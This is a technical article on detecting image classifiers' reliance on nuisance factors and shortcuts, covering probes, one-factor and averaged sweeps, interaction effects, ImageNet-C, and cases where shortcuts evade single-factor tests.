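# Detecting a model's reliance on nuisance factors with one-factor sweeps and interaction analysis

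## Nuisance factors, shortcuts and what an audit measures

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "good weld" and "burn-through" on a production line. Its output should depend only on the weld, but often it also depends on the camera angle, the brightness of the lamp, or the factory that supplied the image. An audit for nuisance factors tries to find such dependence before the classifier goes into use, usually by changing these properties and recording what happens to the output.

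For each image, the classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the decision is the class with the highest logit. A logit can therefore change a lot without changing the decision. Suppose dimming an image lowers the logit for "good weld" from 9 to 4 while every other logit stays below 2. An auditor who records only decisions will miss this drop. The number an audit records for each input is called the input's score. Common choices are a logit, whether the decision was correct (1 or 0), and the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class.

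### Nuisance factors and shortcuts

A nuisance factor is a property of the input, such as rotation or brightness, that should not change the correct answer. Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. Rotation is a nuisance in photographs of welds but not in handwritten digits, where half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. The term has also long been used in experimental design. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, applies it to factors such as room temperature or the operator who prepared a sample, which may affect the measurement but are not the subject of the experiment.

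A shortcut is a cue that a model has learned to rely on and that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) instead use the word for the whole decision rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a simple network on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched the classes, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all separate the two classes in the training data, so a test set drawn in the same way cannot show which of them the network learned. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), "spurious" is largely a synonym for "shortcut",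 and whether a model adopts a cue depends on how easily the model can extract it as well as how well it predicts the label.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the link between the two ideas a formal shape. Write *y* for the label, *z* for the nuisance factor and *x* for the image. In any one environment *D*, the joint distribution is

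p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y).

Only the middle term differs between environments. A cow on grass looks the same everywhere, but the share of cows that stand on grass varies. A model fitted in one environment can do worse in another than a guess that ignores the image. Puli and colleagues prove this for a case in which the correlation between *y* and *z* changes sign.

Suppose a factory photographed most of its defective welds at a second station with a brighter lamp. Brightness then predicts the label "defective" in the training data, which makes it a candidate shortcut. If both stations held the camera at the same angle, rotation does not predict the label. The classifier may still fail on rotated welds because the training images included none.

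### Four claims about a model and a factor

An auditor who reports that this classifier "picks up on brightness" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Readability: an observer can recover the brightness from the model's internal state | A probe, meaning a small model that predicts brightness from the numbers inside the network, tested on new images |
| Sensitivity: the output changes when the brightness changes | The same images at several brightness levels, with everything else held fixed |
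| Accuracy loss: the model makes more errors when the brightness changes | Those images, with correct labels |
| Shortcut use: the model depends on brightness because brightness predicted the label in training | A comparison of models trained with and without that correlation |

Readability is the easiest to establish and implies the least. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove by example that it does not imply sensitivity. In their example, the internal state holds two independent quantities, M and Z, and the classifier outputs only the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, yet changing M never changes the output. Real networks behave similarly. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, added a microscope artefact to images and used them to probe a skin-cancer classifier whose training images never contained it. As they tied the artefact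 more closely to melanoma in these audit images, the probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, although the model could not have learned to rely on it. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model uses the right quantity because a probe can recover it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut. Probes recovered the right quantity perfectly from all twelve (R² = 1.00), including models that ignored it and used the shortcut.

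A failed probe does not show that a model ignores a nuisance factor M. If the internal state holds only M², it carries information about M, but no probe can distinguish M from −M. The sample may also be too small. In Su and Zhang's audit of a benchmark on drone intentions, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the 0.08 they observed was not evidence that there was no correlation. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also notes, citing earlier work, that a cue can affect the output before a simple probe can easily decode it.

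Measuring sensitivity requires an intervention. In Su and Zhang's notation, the distribution of outputs under do(M = m₁) must differ from that under do(M = m₂), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. They call this property "use", but establishing it does not show why the output changes. Comparing the dark and bright photographs in an archive is not enough, because the bright ones may also come from the second station and show different welds. Even a deliberate change to one factor can alter something else. For example, software that rotates an image often leaves blank corners, and the network may respond to the corners. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, measured this effect with an image generator in which changing an object's style also changed its size. The audit's F-statistic, which compares the variation in loss between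 the levels of a factor with the variation within them, rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size.

A model's outputs can depend on a nuisance factor without any loss of accuracy, since a logit can move without changing a decision. Accuracy can also hold steady while decisions change, for example if dimming the images turns five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers right. When accuracy does fall, the fall alone doesn't identify the cause. Sarkar trained a shape classifier on 30,000 images with two planted defects. Horizontal position matched the shape perfectly, and the images covered only a few of the 40 possible orientations. The F-statistic was 45.9 for orientation, which was a gap in the training data, and only 2.1 for position, which was the shortcut. It was 5.8 for scale, which had no planted defect, so ranking the factors by F-statistic would have put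 the shortcut below scale.

An auditor has to consider the training data to show that a model uses a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained models to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. One training set was balanced by age; in another, patients with the condition were on average 11.2 years older than those without. Among models from which a probe could read age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. The correlation between age and the condition in the training data caused this gap, which measuring how well a probe could read age did not reveal.

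Brown and colleagues also report a case that looks like a shortcut but may not be one. Acne patients in a skin dataset were far younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade. When they trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the unfairness did not change systematically (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), so they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. However, this result is close to the one on the original X-ray data, where they took a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.02) as evidence of a shortcut.

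*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) describes a classifier trained to tell two lung cancers apart without any slides from one medical centre. It misclassified 48 of that centre's 256 test images of the first cancer. When the centre's slides of the second cancer only were added to the training set, the errors rose to 198. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to associate the centre's visual signature with the second cancer. Part of the rise could also be due to class balance, because the added slides increased the second cancer's share of the whole training set. The size of the effect also depended on which cancer was omitted. Kheiri and colleagues measure it as the rise in the omitted cancer's error rate minus the change in the included cancer's error rate. Over five runs with the same network and centre, this averaged 1.01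 with one cancer omitted and 0.13 with the other.

Rane and colleagues used a simpler remedy, which was to balance the training data. Their model identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (chance is 50%), and their analysis suggested that sex was the main cue. When they retrained the model on a subsample in which sex did not predict drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, though the smaller training set may account for some of the drop. All these experiments test a way of training, because the retrained models are not the one that will be deployed. An auditor who has only the finished model can establish sensitivity and accuracy loss, but can only show that shortcut use is more or less plausible.

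### The choices that define an audit

An audit's result depends on choices that its headline number does not show. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, stated these choices for a weld classifier. They varied brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, rotation from −30 to 30 degrees and tilt from −20 to 20 degrees. They drew 1,000 settings of all three factors from a Beta distribution, which can make some values within fixed limits more likely than others, and applied each setting to the same image. Their score was the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, as a logit can.

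Each choice affects what the audit can find. A brightness of 0 turns the image black, and no classifier can name a defect in a black image, so some of the influence the audit assigns to brightness reflects missing evidence, not a fault in the model. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, brightness might have looked harmless. For a second classifier, which checks brand emblems in BMW's car plants, the same researchers varied real lighting from 0 to 7,000 lux and rotation through a full circle, so "sensitivity to rotation" means something different in the two audits. The weld audit also used only one image, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether its result holds across the dataset.

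### Main effects and interactions in a 2×2 table

The smallest audit of two factors has four factor settings. Take a classifier tested on the same images upright and rotated, in normal and in dim light, with these invented accuracies in percent:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 96 | 92 |
| Rotated | 90 | 86 |

The main effect of a factor is the change in the average score due to that factor, averaged over the other factors. Rotated images average (90 + 86)/2 = 88 and upright ones (96 + 92)/2 = 94, so the main effect of rotation is −6 points. Images in dim light average 89 and those in normal light 93, so the main effect of brightness is −4 points.

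The interaction is the difference between the joint effect of the factors and the sum of their separate effects. From the baseline setting, upright in normal light, rotation alone lowers accuracy by 6 points and dimming alone lowers it by 4. If the effects add, accuracy on images that are both rotated and dim should be 96 − 10 = 86, which matches the measured value. Weisstein's *Interaction Effect* gives the general formula μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀, where each μ is the average score in one cell and the subscripts mark which factors have changed. Here the interaction is 86 − 90 − 92 + 96 = 0, so the effects are additive.

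A second classifier differs in one cell:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 96 | 92 |
| Rotated | 90 | 60 |

The interaction is now 60 − 90 − 92 + 96 = −26 points. Rotation alone still lowers the score by 6 points and dimming alone by 4, so a sweep that varies one factor from the baseline setting gives the same result for both classifiers. The main effects do change, to 75 − 94 = −19 for rotation and 76 − 93 = −17 for brightness, because they average over the setting that combines rotation and dimming. The −19 averages a 6-point drop in normal light and a 32-point drop in dim light, so it doesn't describe the effect of rotation in either condition.

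The average effect of rotation also depends on how often each condition occurs. If only one image in ten is dim, the main effect of rotation shrinks to 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−32) = −8.6, while the contrast between the four cells stays at −26. Many textbooks report the interaction as half the contrast, or −13. Methods that divide up a score's variance instead use what remains in each cell after removing the overall mean and the main effects, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes. With equal weights, the overall mean here is 84.5, the rotated row is 9.5 below it and the dim column is 8.5 below it. These figures predict a score of 66.5 for the bad cell. Its actual score is 6.5 lower, so its interaction term is −6.5, a quarter of the contrast.

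The choice of score can create or remove an interaction. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Adding the separate excess risks predicts 30.9, somewhat below the observed joint effect, while multiplying the risks predicts 221.3, far above it. Similarly, the effects in the first table above add up in percentage points, but if they added up in log-odds, the last cell would be about 81 instead of 86.

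Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the score makes the effects additive, and they warn against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to achieve additivity. The 26-point interaction is removable, but only on a scale that treats the step from 92 to 96 percent as equal to the step from 60 to 90. If dimming instead raised accuracy on rotated images and lowered it on upright ones, no change of scale could remove the interaction.

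## One-factor sweeps and what they can establish

Auditors often leave the fourth cell of such a table empty because they start from one setting of the factors, change one factor, put it back and change the next. This saves many tests, and for some models it loses no information.

### Running a baseline sweep

A baseline sweep varies one factor over its range while the others stay at their baseline settings. For the weld classifier, the baseline might be the photograph as it left the camera, with no rotation, brightness 1.0, and no tilt. However, an unmodified photograph is not always neutral. If the camera at the second station is mounted five degrees off level, rotating its photographs by 10 degrees puts the welds at 5 or 15 degrees, depending on the direction, and the average combines them with welds from the first station at 10 degrees.

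The levels of each factor should span the conditions of use and be spaced closely enough to catch a dip in performance. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, describe a common form of sensitivity analysis that moves each factor only to its minimum and maximum. A classifier that fails only between 40 and 50 degrees would pass such a test at 0 and 90. The range should end where people can no longer recognise the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of vision models, leaves out the most severe level of its image corruptions because it often hides the object.

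The auditor then transforms every test image to the first level, records the scores, and repeats this from the originals for each remaining level. Because every level uses the same images, differences between welds cannot explain a difference in scores between levels. Keeping each image's score as well as the average is useful because scores can fall for one class while rising for another.

The last step is to plot the average score against the level and compare it with a threshold. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, give three examples of a threshold: a minimum accuracy, a maximum change in the output and a maximum probability of error. They also want the auditor to state the condition along with the result, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another. For instance, the auditor might report that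 a classifier keeps a given accuracy under random pixel noise of a given severity. The auditor should choose the threshold before running the sweep, because after seeing the curve it is usually possible to find one that the classifier passes.

Here is an invented sweep of three factors at five levels each:

| Factor | Levels | Accuracy at each level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (degrees) | −30, −15, 0, 15, 30 | 82, 93, 96, 95, 91 |
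| Brightness (times original) | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 | 88, 95, 96, 96, 94 |
| Tilt (degrees) | −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | 95, 96, 96, 96, 95 |

With a threshold of 90%, the classifier fails at −30 degrees of rotation and at half brightness, and passes everywhere else. The rotation curve is lopsided, so the auditor might check whether the welds in the training photographs mostly leaned one way.

Accuracy can stay above the threshold under each of two changes but fall below it when they are combined, even if the changes don't interact. Rotating images by 30 degrees lowers accuracy by 5 points, and a brightness of 1.5 lowers it by 2. If these losses add, accuracy on images with both changes is 89%, which is below the threshold.

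The baseline setting is one of the levels of every factor, so the auditor needs to test it only once. For *k* factors at *m* levels, the number of factor settings to test is therefore

1 + k(m − 1).

In the example, the one-factor sweeps need 13 settings in total, while testing every combination needs m^k = 125. With ten factors at five levels, the sweeps need 41 settings, compared with 9,765,625 for every combination. The classifier runs on the whole test set at each setting, so 13 settings and 1,000 images require 13,000 runs.

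### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the historical model for testing by type and severity of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include snow, fog, brightness changes, JPEG compression, and several kinds of noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. The clean images serve as a sixth level shared by all 15 factors, so the formula gives 76 tests. According to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026), each type and severity has 50,000 images, so a full run takes 3.75 million classifications, excluding the clean images.

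Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which was 76.7% for ResNet-50, a later network. The ratios for individual corruptions are more informative. On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). The ratio was 57% on images with altered brightness, so nearly all of the improvement carried over, but it rose to 89% on images blurred as if by frosted glass, where most of the improvement disappeared. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative version that first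 subtracts each network's error on clean images. By that measure, robustness changed little from AlexNet to ResNet.

Adding up the error rates at the five severities hides how error changes with severity. A classifier with error rates of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60% gets the same total as one with 20% throughout, although only the first has an error rate that rises sharply at the highest severity. *SwordBench* treats each severity separately for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that Gaussian noise visibly lowers its accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4.

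The ratio also depends on the reference network, so corruption errors from different test sets aren't directly comparable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to models that take both images and text, using the model with the lowest baseline accuracy on each test set as the reference. On a test set where the reference model was right 85.3% of the time, the best model's mean corruption error was between 56% and 71%, depending on the category of corruption. On a harder test set, where the reference model was right 31.2% of the time, every model's mean corruption error was between 85% and 102%.

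ImageNet-C only approximates a one-factor design. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added noise also has some compression damage. They also generated a new fog cloud for every image, which imitates real weather but makes each fog severity level a family of transformations rather than a single one.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, comes closer to a fine-grained sweep. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which one property, such as rotation, tilt or brightness, changes slightly from frame to frame. The score is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes, so computing it requires no correct labels. It measures erratic predictions better than persistent errors, because a classifier that switches to the wrong class once in 30 steps and stays there scores only 1/30.

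Later work follows the same pattern. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits ImageNet-C with making synthetic corruptions a standard robustness test. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under brightness changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested nine kinds of common image edit on six large models whose output is an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses to classify the image. They measured how far the edits moved the embedding and found that the models were generally not robust. Their measures could also predict the loss of performance in the software that used the embeddings.

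### Averaged sweeps

An averaged sweep also varies one factor, but at each level it averages the score over many values of the others. To compare the two kinds, write *z* for a factor setting, *c* for the baseline setting and f(z) for the average score of the test images at *z*. When factor *j* takes the value *v*, the two sweeps record

baseline: B_j(v) = f(v, others at c) − f(c)

averaged: A_j(v) = E[f(v, others random)] − E[f(all random)],

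where E is the average over the random settings. As Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, set out, each of these is the one-factor term in a different way of splitting a function into separate effects and interactions. The averaged version is the main effect.

A sweep with the other inputs held fixed and a sweep averaged over their values can give very different results, even for a simple function. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) uses Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with each input uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Moving X₂ from 0 to 1 raises Y by 0.1 if the other inputs stay at 0.1, and by 0.9 if they stay at 0.9. The averaged sweep gives a rise of 0.5. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. X₁ and X₄ don't interact with any other input, so the rise in Y from moving either one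 from 0 to 1 is always 1, whatever the values of the others.

Baseline and averaged sweeps can each miss something that the other detects, and some shortcuts go undetected by both. The second classifier of the earlier example fails on images that are both rotated and dim, which lowers its averaged curves but leaves its baseline curves unchanged. Suppose instead that accuracy is 90% on upright images in normal light and on rotated images in dim light, and 80% on the other two combinations. Accuracy then averages 85% for each orientation and each light level, so both averaged curves are flat. A baseline sweep starting from upright images in normal light shows a 10-point drop for each factor.

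A baseline sweep shows an auditor what happens to ordinary photographs if one thing goes wrong. If the auditor expects all the conditions to vary in use and can say how often each occurs, an averaged sweep is more suitable. The standard averaged sweep also assumes that the factors vary independently. Mase and colleagues point out that a baseline sweep needs no probability distribution. The auditor only has to be able to compute the score at the settings being tested.

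The averaged sweep needs more tests than the baseline sweep. With three factors at five levels, the auditor can run all 125 combinations and average over 25 of them for each point on a curve. With ten factors, testing each level with 100 random settings of the other factors takes 10 × 5 × 100 = 5,000 tests, compared with 41 for the baseline sweep. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) makes the same comparison for engineering models, noting that the averaged decomposition requires many integrals, which analysts usually approximate by random sampling, while a decomposition along lines through one reference point requires none.

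### When a baseline sweep is complete

A score is additive if it is a constant plus a separate function of each factor:

f(z) = a + h₁(z₁) + … + h_k(z_k).

In a baseline sweep of factor *j*, all the other terms stay fixed and cancel, which leaves B_j(z_j) = h_j(z_j) − h_j(c_j). Adding these up over all factors gives f(z) − f(c), and therefore

f(z) = f(c) + B₁(z₁) + … + B_k(z_k).

The sweep then gives the model's accuracy at every combination of the levels tested. In the invented example, 13 measurements determine the accuracy at all 125 combinations. At −30 degrees of rotation, half brightness and 20 degrees of tilt, the accuracy is 96 − 14 − 8 − 1 = 73%. Each averaged curve differs from its baseline curve only by a constant. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) gives the general result behind this. If a function can be written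 without a given interaction and all the higher ones that contain it, its decomposition around a baseline point does not contain them either.

Saltelli and colleagues set a stricter condition, calling one-at-a-time analysis perfunctory unless the model is provably linear. They are right about sweeps that take only one or two steps per factor. In the function above, raising X₁ by 10% from 0.1 increases Y by 1.75%, while the same step in X₄ increases it by 8.3%, even though the two factors matter equally over their full ranges. A sweep with enough levels captures nonlinear effects, so it only requires the model to be additive.

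The sweep cannot confirm that the score is additive. Adding the term d(z₁ − c₁)(z₂ − c₂) to any model's score leaves every curve unchanged, however large *d* is. The term is zero whenever either factor is at its baseline value, and at least one of them is at every setting in the sweep. More levels or more images do not help, because they add measurements on the same lines. Mase and colleagues' formula for a two-factor interaction includes the score at a setting where both factors have changed, which a baseline sweep never records.

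One extra test that changes two factors together can refute additivity, if the score differs from the sweep's prediction, as it does for the second classifier. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so testing each pair once roughly doubles the number of tests, from 41 to 86. A score that matches the prediction is weaker evidence for additivity, since an interaction may appear only at other levels or only when three factors change. Similarly, a difference in shape between the baseline and averaged curves proves that there is an interaction, but there may be one even if the shapes match.

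Accuracy is also unlikely to be additive, because it can't fall below 0%. If accuracy starts at 96%, and rotation alone lowers it by 60 points and dimming alone by 50, an additive model predicts −14% for both together. A logit has no lower limit, so it can be additive over a wider range of conditions.

### The volume argument

Saltelli and Annoni argue geometrically, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), that one-at-a-time testing explores very little of what a model can do. Rescale every factor so that its range has length 1. The possible factor settings then fill a cube with *k* dimensions, with the baseline setting at its centre. Moving a single factor by at most ½ never takes the auditor further than ½ from the centre, so every tested setting lies inside the sphere that just touches the faces of the cube. The share of the cube inside this sphere is

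π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1)),

a formula that *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) derives from the volume of a sphere in any number of dimensions. Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. For ten factors, the share is π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), or about 306 / 122,880.

| Number of factors | Share of the cube inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.524 |
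| 5 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |

Saltelli and colleagues conclude that a sweep of ten factors leaves more than 99.75% of the settings unexplored. In a study of a battery simulation, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues call the remaining 0.0025 a "very generous upper bound". It is generous because the swept settings lie on *k* lines that cross at the centre of the sphere, and lines have no volume. Even the smallest convex shape that contains these lines takes up only 1/k! of the cube, which is a sixth for three factors and less than one part in three million for ten.

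In many image audits the baseline is at a corner of the cube, because an image cannot have less than zero noise or blur. The result is the same, because the settings within a distance of one full range from the corner make up the same share of the cube as the inscribed sphere.

Any finite set of tests has zero volume, including one that varies all the factors at random. But randomly scattered settings fill the cube more closely as their number grows, while extra levels in a sweep never come nearer to most of the corners. The volume argument gives every part of the cube equal weight, though a setting with ten factors near their limits may hardly ever occur in use. If the score is additive, the untested volume does no harm. So the argument shows how much room there is for an interaction that the sweep misses, but not that one exists. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli's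 short UABDivulga article for a general audience, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

### The case for sweeps

Sweeps remain popular for good reasons. Saltelli and colleagues oppose relying on them but grant that they are easy to interpret, because if only one factor has moved, it must have caused any change in the output. For images, this holds as long as the transformation has no side effects, such as blank corners. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, call changing one factor at a time the simplest way to find the important factors without fitting a model of the output or making further assumptions. When all the factors vary together, the analyst needs such a model or further assumptions to separate their effects.

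A failure in a sweep is also solid evidence. If accuracy is 82% at −30 degrees, the classifier has a problem there whatever interactions exist elsewhere. Unlike a single sensitivity figure, the curve shows in which direction accuracy falls and where the drop begins. An engineer who sees that accuracy stays above 90% between −15 and 30 degrees can fit a bracket that keeps the camera within those limits, provided the other conditions stay near the baseline.

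Changing one factor at a time also keeps images fairly close to real ones. An inspector may still recognise a defect in a photograph that is dim, blurred or noisy, but may not in one that is all three. If the inspector can't recognise it, an error by the classifier doesn't reveal a fault. Mase and colleagues describe a similar problem in tabular data, where mixing values from different patients can create a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. A model has seen few or no such cases in training, so its output for them may mean little.

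Staying close to the baseline can also hide errors in a model. Saltelli and colleagues note that modellers like changing one input at a time partly because the simulation is less likely to crash. They add that this is why moving all the inputs together is a good way to find errors. For an image classifier, the auditor has to decide which combinations could occur in the factory and which only the software can produce.

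Yu and Joseph count only *k* + 1 runs for a design that changes each of *k* factors once, so the auditor can repeat it from other starting settings, including random ones, as *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* describes. Two sweeps, one in normal light and one in dim light, would have been enough to reveal the interaction in the second classifier, because its rotation curve falls much further in dim light.

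## How a shortcut can pass every one-factor test

A classifier can depend heavily on a shortcut and still produce a flat curve in every sweep. Lower accuracy in one class may offset higher accuracy in another, the classifier may fail only when two factors change together, or other cues may compensate for the one the auditor changed. Repeating the sweep under a different condition, such as dim light, does not always reveal the shortcut, and sometimes the auditor has to record a different score.

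### Losses in one class, gains in another

Suppose a classifier sorts images into classes A and B by brightness alone, calling every bright image A and every dark image B. The auditor has equally many images of each class and tests all of them at both brightness levels:

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on class A | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on class B | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all images | 50% | 50% |
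| Share of images called A | 100% | 0% |

The overall accuracy curve is flat, although brightness decides every answer. Neither a baseline sweep nor an averaged sweep detects this reliance. The baseline sweep holds the other nuisance factors fixed, but it still averages over the test images, and so over the classes. Plotting the predicted class instead of accuracy reveals the shortcut and doesn't require correct labels.

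Any auditor would notice an accuracy of 50% on two classes, but a milder version of the shortcut is easier to miss. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of each class in normal light. Brightening the images raises accuracy on A to 98% and lowers it on B to 82%, and dimming them does the reverse. Overall accuracy is 90% at all three light levels, but the share of images the classifier labels A rises from 42% in dim light to 58% in bright light.

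Write a_A and a_B for the accuracy on each class. With equally many images of each,

overall accuracy = (a_A + a_B)/2

share called A = (a_A + 1 − a_B)/2.

The auditor needs to plot both overall accuracy and the share of inputs called A. Overall accuracy depends on the sum of the two classes' accuracies and the share called A depends on their difference, so both curves are flat only if neither class's accuracy changes. For example, if dimming makes the classifier mistake A for B and B for A equally often, the share called A stays at 50% and only the overall accuracy falls.

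The cancellation also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If 80% of the images belong to A, the milder classifier scores 94.8% in bright light and 85.2% in dim light. With a threshold of 90%, it fails in dim light on this test set, although it passes on the balanced one.

If the auditor records logits, the logit of one fixed class works better than that of the correct class, because brightening moves the fixed class's logit in the same direction for every image. Recording the correct class's logit does not help, because brightening raises it for images of A and lowers it for images of B, so the average can stay flat.

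Statisticians know the same problem from tabular data. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and every X is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of X₂ is −5 for half of the observations and +5 for the other half, so it averages zero. They fitted a model made of many small decision trees, and its averaged curve for X₂ suggested that X₂ hardly mattered. When they drew a separate curve for each observation, some curves rose steeply and others fell. In the image audit, brightness plays the part of X₂ and the class that of X₃.

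Goldstein and colleagues found a milder case in Boston house-price data. The averaged curve for home age was largely flat, but the predicted price rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell elsewhere. They suggest subtracting from each curve its value at a reference level, so that all curves start from zero, and colouring the curves by a second variable. An auditor of an image model can do the same with one curve per image, coloured by class.

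Accuracy by class can also mislead an auditor who doesn't look at the predictions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Gaussian noise lowered the network's average accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%, but its accuracy on frogs was much higher than on the other classes. The network also labelled many noisy images from other classes as frogs, so its high accuracy on frogs isn't evidence that it recognises them well in noise. These errors don't show that it learned noise as a shortcut for frogs either, since noise may not have predicted any label in training.

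### A failure that needs two changes

Suppose a factory's night shift photographed its welds in dim light with the camera turned, and nearly all of those photographs showed defects. Rotated images in normal light and upright images in dim light were equally common in both classes. A classifier could learn to call a weld defective whenever the image is both rotated and dark. Its accuracy on good welds might then be:

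| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated | 100% | 0% |

A baseline sweep from upright, bright images misses this failure, as it did with the earlier classifier that failed on rotated, dim images. Recording logits doesn't help if the logit also changes only when both factors change. In an averaged sweep with equal weights, accuracy drops to 50% for rotated images, but a classifier that misjudged half of the rotated images at every brightness level would produce the same rotation curve.

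How much an averaged sweep detects depends on how rare the combination is. If each factor has *m* equally common levels, and the classifier fails only when *t* factors all take one particular level, the averaged curve of each of these factors drops at that level by

100 / m^(t − 1) percentage points.

With five levels, the drop on good welds is 20 points for a failure that depends on two factors, 4 points for three and 0.8 points for four. A 90% threshold would catch only the two-factor failure. On a balanced test set the drops are half as large, because the classifier's answer, "defective", is right for the other half of the images, and even the two-factor failure would only just reach the threshold.

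Random sampling can also miss a combination entirely. If the auditor tests each level with 100 random settings of the other factors, the chance that none of them completes a particular combination of four factors is (1 − 1/125)^100, or about 45%.

A second rotation sweep on dark images can reveal the shortcut, as can a single test that varies both rotation and brightness. When factors interact, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises presenting the conditions separately or fitting a model that estimates the interaction.

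### Cues that back each other up

In the third case, the classifier has more evidence than it needs. Suppose it adds up three cues, each pointing to either the correct class or the wrong one. The true cue, such as the shape of the weld, has weight 1, and two shortcuts have weight 0.6 each. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and the decision is correct if the margin is above zero. Reversing a cue means editing the image so that the cue points to the wrong class.

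| Shortcuts reversed | Margin | Probability of the correct class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | 0.90 | Correct |
| One | 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.73 | Correct |
| Both | 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.45 | Wrong |

A flip test changes one suspected cue and checks whether the decision changes. Here it misses both shortcuts, as does a baseline sweep that records accuracy. But reversing either cue alone lowers the margin by 1.2, more than half its original value. An auditor who records the margin can therefore detect both shortcuts by reversing one cue at a time, while one who records only decisions has to reverse both cues together.

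An averaged sweep may detect the problem, depending on how the auditor sets the other shortcut. If the other shortcut agrees with the label on half the images, reversing one shortcut lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. If the auditor leaves the other shortcut as it was in the training data, where it might agree with the label on 95% of images, accuracy falls only to 95%.

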